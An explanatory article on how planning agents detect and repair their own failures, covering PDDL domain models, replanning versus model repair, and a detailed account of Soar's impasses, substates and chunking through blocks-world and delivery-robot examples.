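# How agents detect and repair failures in their own planning: Soar, MIDCA, HYDRA and language-model agents

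## Planning agents and the level above them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs that work out a sequence of actions before acting. A planning agent is such a program connected to a physical or simulated world. It takes in observations, makes a plan and carries it out. Plans often fail, and the usual response is to plan again. Since the early 1980s, a smaller line of work has given the agent a further level of processing that monitors the planning itself and changes how the agent plans when the planning goes wrong. Soar, MIDCA and HYDRA are three designs with detailed mechanisms for doing this. People who build agents on large language models now face the same problem.

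### A robot, a parcel and a door

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel from a mail room to an office, and the door between them is closed. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. Here it specifies which room the robot is in, where the parcel is (mail room, gripper or office) and whether the door is open, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible states. An *action* changes one state into another, and this robot has four: pick up, open door, drive through and put down. The *goal* is a condition on states, here that the parcel is in the office. A *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to achieve the goal.

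To find a plan, the robot needs a *domain model*, which describes the possible actions and events, when they can happen and what they change. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard notation, a transition system Σ = (S, A, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and γ is the successor function, which maps a state and an action to the next state. A planning problem adds a starting state s₀ and a goal g. A plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ solves the problem if applying γ to each action in turn, starting from s₀, ends in a state where g holds.

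In this robot's model, "open door" always works, because γ maps any state with a closed door to the same state with the door open. The plan "pick up, open door, drive through, put down" therefore solves the problem. If the caretaker starts locking the door, the plan still solves the problem as defined, since the definition refers only to γ, but the robot pushes at the door and it stays shut. Checking the plan against the model will never expose this fault, because the model itself is wrong.

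### PDDL and PDDL+

Most planning researchers write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A committee chaired by Drew McDermott produced it for a 1998 planning competition, so that different planners could compete on the same problems. The manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), describes the language as a way to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates, the possible actions and their effects. The committee deliberately left out what it called advice, meaning hints about which action to try for which goal.

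The robot's faulty action takes three lines:

```
(:action open-door
  :parameters ()
  :effect (door-open))
```

The action has no precondition, so in PDDL it is always executable. Its effect is also unconditional. A more accurate version would replace the last line with `:effect (when (not (locked)) (door-open))`. The robot could then still push at a locked door, but the door would stay closed in the model, as it does in the building. Adding a precondition would instead forbid the attempt.

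Two other features of PDDL matter when a model is wrong. It keeps the domain (the actions) separate from the problem (the starting state and the goal), so an error in one action's definition affects every delivery that uses that action. PDDL also assumes that an action changes only the facts listed in its effects. Once the robot opens the door, the door stays open in the model until some action closes it.

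In early PDDL, the world changed only through the agent's actions, so the language could not naturally express a door with a spring closer. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2011), first published in 2006, describes PDDL+, which removes this restriction. It adds *events*, which are instantaneous changes, and *processes*, which change numeric quantities continuously over time. For the spring closer, a process would run a timer while the door is open, and an event would shut the door when the timer reached ten seconds. Fox and Long's own example is a solar-powered planetary lander. A daybreak event fires when a clock variable reaches zero, and a process drains the battery whenever demand for power exceeds supply.

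The agent does not choose whether an event or process happens. Each takes effect as soon as its conditions hold. The plan lists only the agent's actions, but the planner still has to predict the events and processes. This makes PDDL+ planning hard, and in general undecidable, although Fox and Long identify restricted cases in which a program can always determine whether a plan exists. PDDL+ also requires a complete description of the domain. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) points out that simulators usually reveal only some of their variables, so the designer fills the gaps with assumptions. Those assumptions are a likely source of errors like the one about the door.

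### The object level and the meta-level

An agent's ability to notice faults in its own model is usually described using three levels. In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja (2008) call the world the *ground level*. Above it is the *object level*, the part of the agent that perceives, plans and acts. Above that is the *meta-level*, which relates to the object level roughly as the object level relates to the world. The meta-level receives information about the agent's reasoning from the object level, which is called *monitoring*, and changes that reasoning, which is called *control*.

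Cox, Oates and Perlis (2011), in *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, trace the division to Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens's psychological model of human memory and thought, in which the meta-level contains a working model of the object level.

Cox and Raja use two examples to show the difference between monitoring and control. One is an anytime planner, a program that always has a best plan so far and improves it for as long as it runs. Its meta-level repeatedly decides whether the expected gain from more planning is worth the time. That is nearly pure control and requires no observation of the world. The other is Meta-AQUA, which reads stories and tries to explain the odd events in them. It records its own explanatory steps, and when an explanation fails, a learning component examines the record, works out why and sets goals for what to learn. Meta-AQUA takes no actions in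 any world, so its meta-level mostly does monitoring. Cox and Raja remarked in 2008 that researchers had studied monitoring much less than control.

For the delivery robot, a camera image of a closed door is ordinary perception and belongs to the object level. The meta-level would use facts about planning and execution, such as that the planner has produced the same plan six times and execution has stopped at the same action each time. The condition that activates the meta-level is called its *trigger*. A badly set trigger can delay the delivery, because the robot isn't delivering the parcel while it examines its planner.

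### How much counts as metacognition

The general word for this activity is *metacognition*, and authors disagree about how much it covers. In the narrow sense, it means reasoning about reasoning. Cox and colleagues favour this sense, which excludes even knowledge about one's own knowledge, since a stored fact is not a process. The 2011 paper by Cox and colleagues uses *metareasoning* for the narrow sense and *metacognition* for a broader one that includes self-models, feelings of confidence and much else. They had built a module called the Meta-Cognitive Loop, which attaches to another system and watches for violated expectations. They concede that their versions for robot navigation and reinforcement learning were not strictly metacognitive, because those versions monitored and corrected behaviour directly.

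Kralik, Lee and colleagues define metacognition broadly in *Metacognition for a Common Model of Cognition*. They sort mental processes into perception, decision and action, and count a process as metacognitive if and only if it exchanges input or output with another process of the same type. Their list of components includes planning and mental simulation. A route planner that passes its result to a task scheduler would seem to qualify, since both make decisions. Cox and colleagues replied in 2021 that calling planning metacognitive "stretches the use of the term" for little benefit.

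The objection seems right for comparing agent designs. If planning counts as a meta-level, the delivery robot already has one, and we can't ask whether adding one helps. Kralik and colleagues, however, wanted to collect findings from neuroscience, psychology and robotics under one heading, and a loose definition suits that purpose better.

The narrow definition also has an unclear boundary, though, and HYDRA works close to it. An agent that compares a door's predicted position with its observed one is reasoning about the world, but it is reasoning about the planner once it treats a mismatch as evidence that the planner's model is wrong.

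### Four responses to a failed plan

*Plan stability*, by Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, gives two broad reasons why plans fail during execution: the observed state differs from the expected one, or the goals change. The locked door is an example of the first. An agent can respond in at least four ways, which differ in what they leave unchanged.

*Replanning* discards the old plan. The planner takes the latest observations as a new starting state and searches again with the same model. The robot should do this if a colleague has moved the parcel to another shelf. Replanning does not help at the locked door, because "open door" still works in the model. The new starting state has the robot holding the parcel in front of a closed door, so the search returns "open door, drive through, put down", and the robot can fail and replan in this way indefinitely.

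*Plan repair* keeps as much of the old plan as it can. Fox and colleagues call the similarity between the old plan and the new one *stability*, and they argue that it is valuable in its own right. They also compared repair with replanning from scratch. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) summarises their result as showing that repair could produce new plans faster and with fewer revisions. If the building has a second route, by a loading ramp, and the model includes it, repair could replace "open door, drive through" with "drive round by the ramp" and leave the rest of the plan alone. The parcel would arrive, but the model would not have changed, so the planner would choose the door again the next day, assuming that way is shorter.

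Mohan and colleagues observe that both methods assume the model is accurate enough and attribute the failure to noisy data or a rare event. *Model repair* drops that assumption and changes the domain model itself, for instance by adding the condition about the lock to "open door". If the model also has an action for fetching a key, every later plan can include that action. But one failed attempt at the door might mean either that the lock is new or that the gripper slipped, and a robot that rewrote its model after every slip could easily make the model worse. Mohan and colleagues therefore distinguish ordinary uncertainty, which a good model should already allow for, from *novelty*, a lasting change in the environment that the model does not cover.

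The remaining response is *changing the reasoning method*, which may be needed even when the model is sound. If the round grows from one parcel to sixty, the planner may run out of time before it finds any plan, and editing "open door" would not help. Cox and colleagues give the example of switching from state-space planning, which searches through possible states, to case-based planning, which adapts plans that worked before. Unlike model repair, this leaves what the PDDL manual calls the physics unchanged and alters how the planner uses it.

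Replanning and plan repair are object-level work because they produce another plan with the same model and planning method. Repairing the model or changing the method is meta-level work because it alters what the agent plans with. Cox and colleagues also let the meta-level change the agent's goals, so the robot might settle for leaving the parcel at reception or ask another robot to deliver it.

### Four kinds of agent

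Soar is a general architecture for intelligent agents. *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) dates Soar's first version to 1982 and credits it to John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom. When a Soar agent's knowledge does not settle what to do next, the agent reaches an *impasse* and opens a subproblem, which it works on with the same mechanisms it uses for everything else. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) contrasts this design with MIDCA's separate module.

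MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture, grew out of a 2011 proposal by Cox and colleagues. It runs one cycle that perceives and acts on the world and another that operates on a *cognitive trace*, a record of the agent's own mental states and mental actions.

HYDRA is a framework for planning agents in worlds whose rules change while the agent is running. Mohan and colleagues at the Palo Alto Research Center and Ben-Gurion University published it in 2023. A HYDRA agent plans in PDDL+, uses several monitors to detect novelty, and then searches for changes to its model that make its predictions match observations again.

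Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model chooses actions or tool calls in a loop. They have no single originator. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) connects them to the older tradition of cognitive architectures, with Soar as its main example. Most language-model agents have no written domain model. Their expectations about doors and parcels are in the model's weights and the prompt, which usually contain no definition of "open door" to correct.

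## Noticing missing knowledge: impasses in Soar

A Soar agent works through a task by choosing one operator at a time, based on knowledge that a programmer supplied or the agent learned. An impasse, which triggers Soar's meta-level work, can arise when the agent is choosing an operator or trying to carry one out. Soar detects impasses with the same machinery that makes its ordinary decisions.

### The decision cycle

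A Soar agent keeps a description of its current situation in *working memory*, which holds sensor data, inferences and goals. Its long-term knowledge of what to do consists of if-then rules. A rule *fires* when its conditions match working memory, and firing usually adds something. The current Soar manual divides each cycle into five phases:

1. *Input.* New sensor data enters working memory.
2. *Proposal.* Rules interpret the data, propose operators and compare the proposals.
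3. *Decision.* A fixed procedure selects one operator or finds an impasse.
4. *Application.* Rules that match the selected operator carry it out, either by changing working memory or by writing a command for the motors.
5. *Output.* Soar sends any commands to the outside world.

In the proposal phase, all rules whose conditions hold fire in parallel. Laird explains that this usually happens in waves. In the delivery robot, one rule might infer from the camera image that the door is closed, a second might then propose "open door", and a third might then compare that proposal with driving round by the ramp. The phase ends at *quiescence*, when no rule has anything left to add or withdraw. A proposal lasts only while its rule still matches, so if a colleague opens the door, "open door" disappears from the list.

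Many older rule-based systems treat each rule as an action, so they need a way to pick which matching rule to fire. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1989), in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, instead describe Soar's rules as retrievals from memory. Retrieving everything relevant does no harm, so Soar fires every matching rule and then chooses among operators. If that choice fails, firing the rules again won't help, because every matching rule has already contributed.

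### How Soar combines preferences

Rules express their comparisons as *preferences*, which are short statements about proposed operators.

| Preference | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | The operator is a candidate. |
| Reject | The operator is not a candidate. |
| Better, worse | One operator beats, or loses to, another named operator. |
| Best, worst | Choose the operator over the alternatives, or only if there are none. |
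| Indifferent | The operator is as good as the other candidates, or as one named candidate. |
| Numeric | As indifferent, with a number that biases the random choice. |
| Require, prohibit | The goal demands this operator, or rules it out. |

In Laird's account, the numbers encode expected future reward, and the agent can adjust them by reinforcement learning. Different rules create preferences independently, so nothing guarantees that the preferences agree. The decision procedure combines them in eight steps, always in the same order:

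1. If exactly one operator is required and it is not prohibited, select it. If several are required, or a required one is also prohibited, stop with an impasse.
2. Otherwise, collect the acceptable operators.
3. Remove the prohibited ones.
4. Remove the rejected ones.
5. Remove any operator that is worse than another candidate.
6. If any remaining candidate has a "best" preference, remove those that don't.
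7. Remove candidates with a "worst" preference, unless they all have one.
8. If the remaining candidates are all mutually indifferent, choose among them, by default at random. If not, stop with a tie.

After each of steps 4 to 7, the procedure counts the remaining candidates. If one remains, the procedure selects it and ends. If none remain, there is an impasse.

The order of the steps determines which preferences take precedence. Suppose one rule marks A as best and another marks B as better than A. Step 5 removes A before step 6 looks for a best candidate, so Soar chooses B over A. The manual calls this counter-intuitive but argues that a direct comparison of two operators should outweigh a judgement about only one. Soar also selects a required operator even if some rule rejects it, because step 1 comes before step 4.

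Step 8 requires an explicit statement that the choice doesn't matter. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987), in *SOAR*, justify random selection only where there is "positive knowledge" that the candidates are equally good. Two operators with no preference between them do not count as equal, because the agent has no information about which is better. The current version also doesn't infer missing statements from existing ones. If A is indifferent to B, and B to C, the procedure still stops with a tie unless there is a statement about A and C.

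### A tie in the blocks world

The blocks world is a standard toy problem in which an agent stacks blocks on a table. Suppose the goal is a tower with A on B, B on C, and C on the table. B is already on C, and A is on the table beside them.

The agent has one proposal rule: if a block has nothing on top of it, and some other place is clear, propose moving the block there. The table always counts as clear. C cannot move because B is on it, so the rule matches exactly three times and proposes three operators:

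- move A onto B
- move B onto the table
- move B onto A

Each proposal comes with an acceptable preference, and the agent has no rules that compare moves. The proposal phase reaches quiescence, when no more rules can fire, and the decision procedure starts. Step 1 finds no required operator, and step 2 collects all three moves. Steps 3 to 7 remove nothing, so three candidates remain at each count. Step 8 finds no indifferent or numeric preferences, so the candidates fail its check that each is indifferent to every other. The procedure returns all three moves as a tie, and the impasse arises before any block has moved. Soar then opens a substate in which the agent can work out which move to make.

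Moving A onto B would finish the tower immediately, but the agent lacks the comparison needed to choose that move. Laird mentions a rule that would settle the choice by rejecting any move of a block already in the tower. With that rule, step 4 would remove both moves of B, and the count immediately afterward would return "move A onto B". *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) gives an example in which removing a rule produces a tie. A simulated baseball pitcher has rules that propose a curve ball and a fast ball to a left-handed batter, and another that ranks the curve ball higher. Without the ranking rule, the pitcher reaches an impasse.

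The blocks-world program in the manual doesn't reach this kind of tie at the start. All three blocks begin on the table, which allows six moves, and the program's preferences let Soar pick one at random, even though the program, like ours, contains no knowledge of which move is good. A programmer who marks every proposal as indifferent in effect switches off the trigger for ties, so the agent guesses. The opposite mistake is to leave equally good moves unmarked, which makes the agent waste time deliberating over a choice that doesn't matter.

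### The types of impasse

The Soar manual classifies impasses in two ways. Its overview sorts them by the knowledge that is missing, into three kinds: no operator is proposed, several are proposed but not adequately ranked, or one is selected that the agent cannot apply. Its detailed account sorts them by the outcome of the decision procedure, into tie, conflict, constraint-failure and no-change impasses, and divides no-change impasses by whether the problem lies with the state or the operator.

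| What the agent cannot do | Detailed type | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an operator | State no-change | There are no candidates, or rules have ruled them all out. |
| Rank the proposals | Tie | Several candidates remain, and they are not mutually indifferent. |
| Rank the proposals | Conflict | Preferences contradict each other, such as A better than B and B better than A. |
| Rank the proposals | Constraint failure | Several operators are required, or one is both required and prohibited. |
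| Apply the selected operator | Operator no-change | The same operator remains selected at the next decision. |

Constraint failure is hard to classify, and neither the manual's overview nor Laird's three-part list mentions it. It fits best with ranking, because the preferences again fail to yield a choice. But adding preferences cannot resolve it, so some of the existing ones must be removed. Step 1 checks for it first, so a constraint failure hides any tie or conflict among the same operators.

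An operator no-change is different because the agent has already chosen an operator. Soar detects the impasse on the next cycle, when the same operator is still selected. One possible cause is that no rule implements the operator directly. "Fetch the parcel", for example, might have to be broken down into driving, gripping and driving back. An impasse doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong, though, because the action may take time in the physical world. In that case, Laird notes, the agent usually just waits.

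An operator no-change impasse can arise when an action has failed or when it is still under way. Suppose the delivery robot's rules propose "open door" whenever the camera shows a closed door. At the locked door, the robot selects this operator and pushes, but the door stays shut. The proposal still matches and the operator remains selected, so an operator no-change impasse arises. A heavy door that takes two seconds to swing open would produce the same impasse. To tell the two apart, the robot needs more knowledge, perhaps a time limit or a memory of how long this door usually takes.

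### Universal subgoaling

The idea behind impasses dates from Soar's early years, when Newell and colleagues wrote that the agent could set up a subgoal for any decision its immediate knowledge failed to settle. This property, which they called *universal subgoaling*, covered choosing an operator, carrying one out, and evaluating the result. They argued that Soar could reflect on its own problem solving, to any depth, because many of these subgoals concern how to control the search for a solution.

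In the 1987 version of Soar, the decision procedure selected states and *problem spaces* (sets of states and operators to search in) as well as operators, so an impasse could arise over any of these. The four types of impasse were tie, conflict, no-change and rejection. Rejection meant that rules had rejected the current choice and left no alternative. The current manual treats this as a state no-change when it concerns operators. The 1987 version had no constraint-failure impasse because it had no require or prohibit preferences. The word "impasse" came from Repair theory, a theory of human cognition. Newell and colleagues had previously called these situations "difficulties".

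They considered Soar's most novel feature to be that it creates goals automatically, and only in response to impasses. Soar doesn't need a separate monitor for this because its decision procedure, which has to run on every cycle anyway, succeeds only when the available knowledge is enough to proceed. The procedure outputs a set of candidates and an impasse type, and Soar only has to check the impasse type. The designer doesn't have to describe normal reasoning for the agent to compare itself against, or set a threshold for how much trouble to tolerate.

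The check also needs no knowledge of the task. Lehman and colleagues point out that the procedure works with operators and preferences among them, whatever the operators are. The same eight steps can find a tie between two pitches, two block moves or two routes to an office. They also apply inside a substate, so an agent that gets stuck while resolving one impasse will detect another.

An impasse means that the knowledge available in the current context is insufficient, which does not necessarily mean that the agent has no relevant knowledge. Lehman and colleagues note that the relevant rules may exist but match only in a different context. For example, the pitcher might have memories of earlier games that would settle the choice, but the rules that retrieve them fire only once the pitcher starts looking for a way to break the tie.

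### Wrong knowledge produces no impasse

The decision procedure checks whether the preferences pick out an operator but cannot check whether those preferences are correct, so a bad rule can lead to a bad choice without an impasse.

Newell and colleagues give an example from the eight puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board. Their program has one rule that marks a move as best if it puts a tile into its target position, and another that marks a move as worst if it undoes the previous move. In their trace, the opening position allows three moves. One puts a tile into its target position, and Soar selects it immediately. The next position allows four moves. One would undo the previous move, and no preference separates the other three, so Soar reaches a tie, the only point in the trace where it stops to deliberate. Newell and colleagues warn that the rule about target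 positions will sometimes cause an incorrect move. When it does, Soar selects that move without reaching an impasse, just as it selected the correct first move.

A blocks-world agent could go wrong in this way indefinitely. Suppose it starts from the same position, with B on C and A on the table, and has a mistaken rule that moving a block onto the table is always best. The agent takes B off C. If it also has a sensible rule that moving B onto C is best when all three blocks are on the table, it puts B back, then takes it off again, and keeps repeating the two moves. Each decision produces a single best choice, so an impasse never occurs. The delivery robot in the previous section replanned endlessly at the locked door for much the same reason, since each step was correct according to the knowledge it had.

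Numeric preferences can also hide missing knowledge. According to the manual, an agent can start a task with arbitrary numbers and improve them through experience. Step 8 treats a numeric preference as a form of indifference, so the agent never reaches a tie among operators with these preferences, even on its first attempt, when the numbers are still arbitrary.

Laird (1988) addressed this problem in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, observing that recovery was especially difficult because chunking, Soar's learning mechanism, adds rules but never modifies existing ones. His solution was to correct the decisions and leave the faulty rules in memory. He demonstrated a general method for doing this with incorrect control knowledge, which guides the choice of operators. The order of the eight steps suggests how a correction can work. If a new rule rejects the move that the mistaken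 rule marks as best, step 4 removes that move before step 6 can favour it. The agent still needs another way to detect the mistake, because the decision procedure gives no sign of error when it returns a clear winner.

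## Resolving an impasse and keeping the answer: substates and chunking

The blocks-world agent has three candidate moves and no preference among them. To resolve this tie impasse, Soar creates a *substate*, a new state in working memory. The substate starts with a description of the problem (a tie, and the three moves involved) and a link to the state where the tie arose, the *superstate*. Rules in the substate can read everything in the superstate through this link. The substate also has its own preferences, so the agent can select and apply operators there without disturbing the superstate.

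### Breaking the tie

Soar doesn't prescribe how to resolve an impasse. According to the Soar manual, the agent might run a search or ask an outside agent for advice. Agents commonly resolve ties by simulating each candidate and comparing the outcomes. Newell and colleagues wrote general rules that do this for any task.

These rules propose an operator to evaluate each tied move. These three operators could also tie in the substate, and Soar would then need another substate to decide which move to evaluate first. The rules prevent this by marking the operators as indifferent, since the order of evaluation doesn't matter.

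Suppose the agent starts by evaluating "move A onto B". It has no rule that gives the move a value directly, so it reaches an operator no-change impasse, and Soar creates another substate below the first. There the general rules copy the position of the blocks, select "move A onto B" and apply it to the copy. The actual blocks stay where they are. The agent now needs some knowledge of the task, namely a way to score the new position. Newell and colleagues use a simple score for the eight puzzle that also works here:

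- 1 if the move puts a block into its goal position
- −1 if the move takes a block out of its goal position
- 0 otherwise

"Move A onto B" scores 1. The score ends the lower impasse, Soar deletes the simulation, and the agent evaluates the other two moves in the same way. Both score −1, because B is already on C, where it belongs. The general rules then turn the scores into preferences for moving A onto B over either move of B. These preferences apply to operators in the superstate, so they count as *results* of the substate. The decision procedure can now discard both moves of B and select "move A onto B". Soar deletes the substate and everything in it except the results, and the agent moves A.

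A result needs support once the substate is gone, so Soar builds a temporary rule, called a *justification*, whose conditions are the superstate facts that the result depended on. If one of those facts changes, the justification no longer matches and Soar withdraws the preference, unless something else supports it.

This kind of look-ahead is only as accurate as the rules that simulate the moves. The delivery robot's rule for "open door" always succeeds, so the robot would give the route through the locked door a good score.

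### Planning and task decomposition

The blocks-world agent looks only one move ahead because it can score any position. Suppose it could only recognise a finished tower. After simulating a move that didn't finish the tower, it would have to choose another move within the simulation, reach another tie and open another substate. It would end up doing a depth-first search without being programmed to. Newell and colleagues show that other search methods arise in the same way from small differences in knowledge. If the agent scores every position and takes the best, it does steepest-ascent hill climbing. If it knows that an opponent makes every other move, it does a minimax search. Newell and colleagues reproduced about thirty such methods in early versions of Soar, often by adding only one or two rules.

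Task decomposition starts from an operator no-change impasse. In the substate, the agent proposes simpler operators that together carry out the selected one. In Laird's example, "move block" breaks down into "pick up" and "put down", which break down into gripper movements. The steps depend on what the agent knows when it reaches the impasse, not on a stored plan, and the agent can plan or consult its memory along the way.

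Newell and colleagues tested the approach by rebuilding part of R1, an expert system of about 3,300 rules that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Their version, R1-Soar, eventually covered about a quarter of what R1 did. Rules could carry out 26 of its 34 operators directly. The other eight, such as "configure cabinet", needed substates.

### How chunking builds a rule

Without learning, the agent would repeat its simulations every time it met the same tie. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, describe a mechanism that acquires rules from the agent's experience of pursuing goals. Each new rule, or *chunk*, summarises the work of a substate. Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the manual's chapter on the current version, notes that chunking is off by default. When a programmer turns it on, Soar learns as soon as a substate produces a result:

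1. *Trace back.* Soar starts from the rule that created the result and looks at the facts it matched. Facts from the superstate become conditions of the new rule. For facts created inside the substate, Soar goes back to the rules that created them, and continues until it has found all the superstate facts involved.
2. *Generalise.* Soar replaces particular objects with variables where the reasoning did not depend on their identity. It keeps any restrictions that the original rules placed on them.
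3. *Store.* Soar adds the rule to long-term memory, where it can fire immediately.

Suppose the agent has scored "move A onto B" and "move B onto the table", and has just created the preference for moving A. The preference came from comparing 1 with −1. The score of 1 depended on two facts: the move would put A on B, and the goal has A on B. The score of −1 depended on B being on C, the goal having B on C, and the move taking B somewhere else. In plain words, the new rule is:

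```
IF    move 1 is a candidate that would put block x on y
AND   the goal has x on y
AND   move 2 is a candidate that would take block z off w
AND   the goal has z on w
THEN  move 1 is better than move 2
```

The rule leaves out where A started and where any other blocks are, because the evaluation never used those facts. It also uses two variables for block B, which appears both as the place where A would go (y) and as the block that would leave C (z). The 1987 version of chunking used the same variable wherever the same object appeared, so its rule would have applied only when y and z were the same block. The current version uses one variable only if the reasoning connected the two appearances, which it didn't here. The Soar manual illustrates the effect of this change with an arithmetic agent that learned 1,263 rules in Soar 9.4 but only 8 in Soar 9.6.

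The new rule also matches "move A onto B" against "move B onto A", so it supplies the remaining preference before the agent has simulated the last move. The next time the agent encounters this arrangement of blocks, the rule fires twice during the proposal phase, once for each move of B. The decision procedure discards both moves and selects "move A onto B" without an impasse. The same happens with other blocks, provided one move puts a block in its goal position and every alternative moves a block out of its goal position.

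Chunking also preserves the evaluation's faults. If all three blocks start on the table, "move A onto B" and "move B onto C" both score 1, although the agent should move B first because otherwise it has to take A off again to move B. A rule learned from that comparison would treat the two moves as equally good, and the agent would no longer stop to compare them. Newell and colleagues acknowledge that chunking saves the agent from looking ahead but that its path still depends on the original scoring method.

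### What the experiments measured

Newell and colleagues measured the effect of chunking on one eight-puzzle problem by counting the board positions that Soar examined. Soar examined 20 positions without learning and 15 on its first attempt with chunking, because rules it learned early in the problem helped later in the same problem. When it solved the problem again, it examined 10. In a separate test, Soar first learned on a puzzle with different starting and final positions, then solved the original problem with learning off. It examined 16 positions, so some of what it had learned carried over.

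They also ran R1-Soar on a small configuration task with different amounts of hand-written knowledge about which operators to prefer. The table shows the number of decision cycles.

| Hand-written preference rules | No learning | While learning | Same task again | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 | 59 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 | 12 |

The "while learning" column is better evidence that the rules generalise than the drop to seven cycles, because it covers a first attempt. The drop came when the agent repeated a task it had just solved. A little expert knowledge can also help a lot, since two hand-written rules saved more cycles than chunking did on the first attempt. Soar learned far more rules than the programmers wrote because its rules were more specific.

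A larger test used 15 typical computer orders and an extended version of R1-Soar. The researchers alternated passes with learning off and on, and kept all the learned rules throughout. The first learning pass cut the number of decisions by an average of 14 per cent, mainly because rules learned within an order helped with the rest of that order. Learning from one order had only a small effect on the others, and sometimes made them slower. After two learning passes, decisions were 84 per cent below the original level, but by then Soar had seen every order several times. Newell and colleagues attribute part of the weak transfer to their own rules. Many of these tested for particular numbers when comparing two values would have been enough, and the learned rules included the same numbers.

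### Rules that are too general

Newell and colleagues traced some of the slower runs instead to learned rules that were too general and sent the agent down wrong paths, from which it took time to recover. Laird says the current version of chunking is designed to produce rules that are as general as possible without being over-general, but the manual describes several ways over-general rules can still arise.

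Chunking can learn an overly general rule when the reasoning depends on a fact being absent. Suppose the delivery robot lists obstacles in a substate and prefers a route if the list is empty. Chunking cannot trace why a fact was missing from the substate, so it leaves that condition out of the rule. The learned rule may then prefer the route even when a trolley is blocking it. The programmer can fix this by keeping the list in the superstate, where chunking can include "no obstacle" as a condition. Soar also has a setting that rejects any rule whose reasoning relied on a fact missing from the substate, but some agents use such reasoning so often that they would learn nothing with it on.

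Preferences within the substate can cause a similar problem. An agent might mark an operator as worst so that it is tried last, and the operator might then produce a result that is valid only because every alternative has already failed. By default, chunking ignores the preferences that led to each choice, so the new rule omits the requirement to try the alternatives first. An optional setting makes Soar trace those preferences too, which makes the rules more specific but takes extra processing. A rule's conditions can also omit knowledge that the agent retrieved from long-term memory into a substate. The manual suggests retrieving it in a higher state instead.

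Chunking also relies on the substate reaching the same result every time. Laird notes that Soar therefore doesn't use it for decisions made with numeric preferences, although he plans to let Soar learn rules from these decisions once the agent has enough experience for the rules to be reliable.

These remedies make a rule faithful to the substate's reasoning, which is what the manual means by a *correct* rule, but the reasoning itself can still be wrong. If the delivery robot simulates opening the locked door and learns to prefer that route, the rule is still correct in this sense. The rule also removes the tie that made the robot think about the choice.

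### Rules that cost too much to match

The experiments above counted decisions, but fewer decisions do not always mean less computing time. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) showed in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* that a learned rule can take so long to match that the agent becomes much slower overall, even though it takes fewer steps.

For example, an agent with good preferences can go straight to its destination on a grid, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the route. The learned rule needs a condition for each link in the route but may omit the preferences that guided the search. To match the rule, Soar may have to consider every path of that length. If each point has four neighbours, there are up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, paths of ten steps. This search now happens in the rule matcher instead of through the agent's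 decisions, so the agent cannot control it.

Tambe and colleagues proposed restricting the language in which agents express rules and facts, so that matching any learned rule takes a limited amount of computation. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* compares this with methods that try to produce rules needing less computation. Those methods cannot guarantee that using a rule will take no more computation than the problem solving it replaced. The restriction does limit this computation, but it applies to all of the agent's rules, including those written by hand. Later researchers instead looked for the steps in chunking that make rules need more computation, such as leaving out the preferences that guided the original search.

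Building the rules also takes time, but Laird reports that this time is minimal in the current version and that the gains in performance are much larger.

### Stale results and endless substates

The world can change while an agent is working in a substate. The manual describes an exploration robot that decides to travel to a distant place, partly because it has enough power. If the power then fails, the decision may stay in memory and the robot may continue the trip. Justifications don't solve this, because they support results in the superstate, and an operator stored the decision in the substate as a lasting change.

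Soar handles this with the *goal dependency set*, a list of the superstate facts behind any lasting changes in a substate. If one of those facts changes, Soar deletes the whole substate and, if the impasse remains, starts a new one. This may discard useful work, but according to the manual it takes less work than finding exactly which conclusions are out of date. Soar learns nothing from the abandoned attempt. An agent that needs to remember something despite such changes must store it in the top state.

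A substate can also fail to produce a result. If no rule proposes an operator there, Soar reaches another impasse and opens another substate, which may have the same problem. Newell and colleagues warn that this can continue without end. They supplied 52 general rules to prevent it, including the ones that evaluate ties. If the agent has evaluated every tied operator and still can't choose, these rules mark the operators as indifferent so Soar can pick one. If the agent is stuck with no operators to propose, the rules reject an earlier choice so it can try another path. Soar halts if nothing is left to reject.

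Look-ahead can also run too long, especially in the blocks world, where an agent can keep moving B off C and back again. A rule that limits the depth of the search prevents this. Laird also suggests that the agent monitor the time it spends in a substate and, if time is running out, accept a poor or even random choice so that it can act without knowing which move is better.

### The sense in which Soar reasons about itself

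The substate for the blocks-world tie is metacognitive even in the narrow sense of reasoning about reasoning, because it deals with a choice the agent failed to make and its result changes how the agent makes that choice. Laird calls this "going meta".

Some substates don't fit this description. When the delivery robot breaks "fetch the parcel" into steps, its substate is about rooms and parcels. The mechanism is the same as in the blocks world, but the robot is reasoning about its task.

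A Soar agent can also examine its current reasoning much more fully than its past reasoning. While a substate exists, the agent's rules can examine the impasse, the candidate operators and all the states above. Once the impasse ends, Soar deletes everything in the substate except the results. Soar's *episodic memory* stores a snapshot at the end of each decision, but the snapshot includes only the top state. The agent can later recall that it chose to move A onto B, but not the simulations that led to the choice.

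Soar records which rules fired in a substate and what they matched, because chunking needs this information. A programmer can inspect the record with Soar's explainer, but the agent's own rules cannot match against it. The agent also cannot read the rules in its long-term memory. As Rosenbloom and colleagues explain, firing a rule puts only its output into working memory. If a learned preference later proves wrong, the agent can look up the scores behind it only if the programmer has written rules that save them in the top state.

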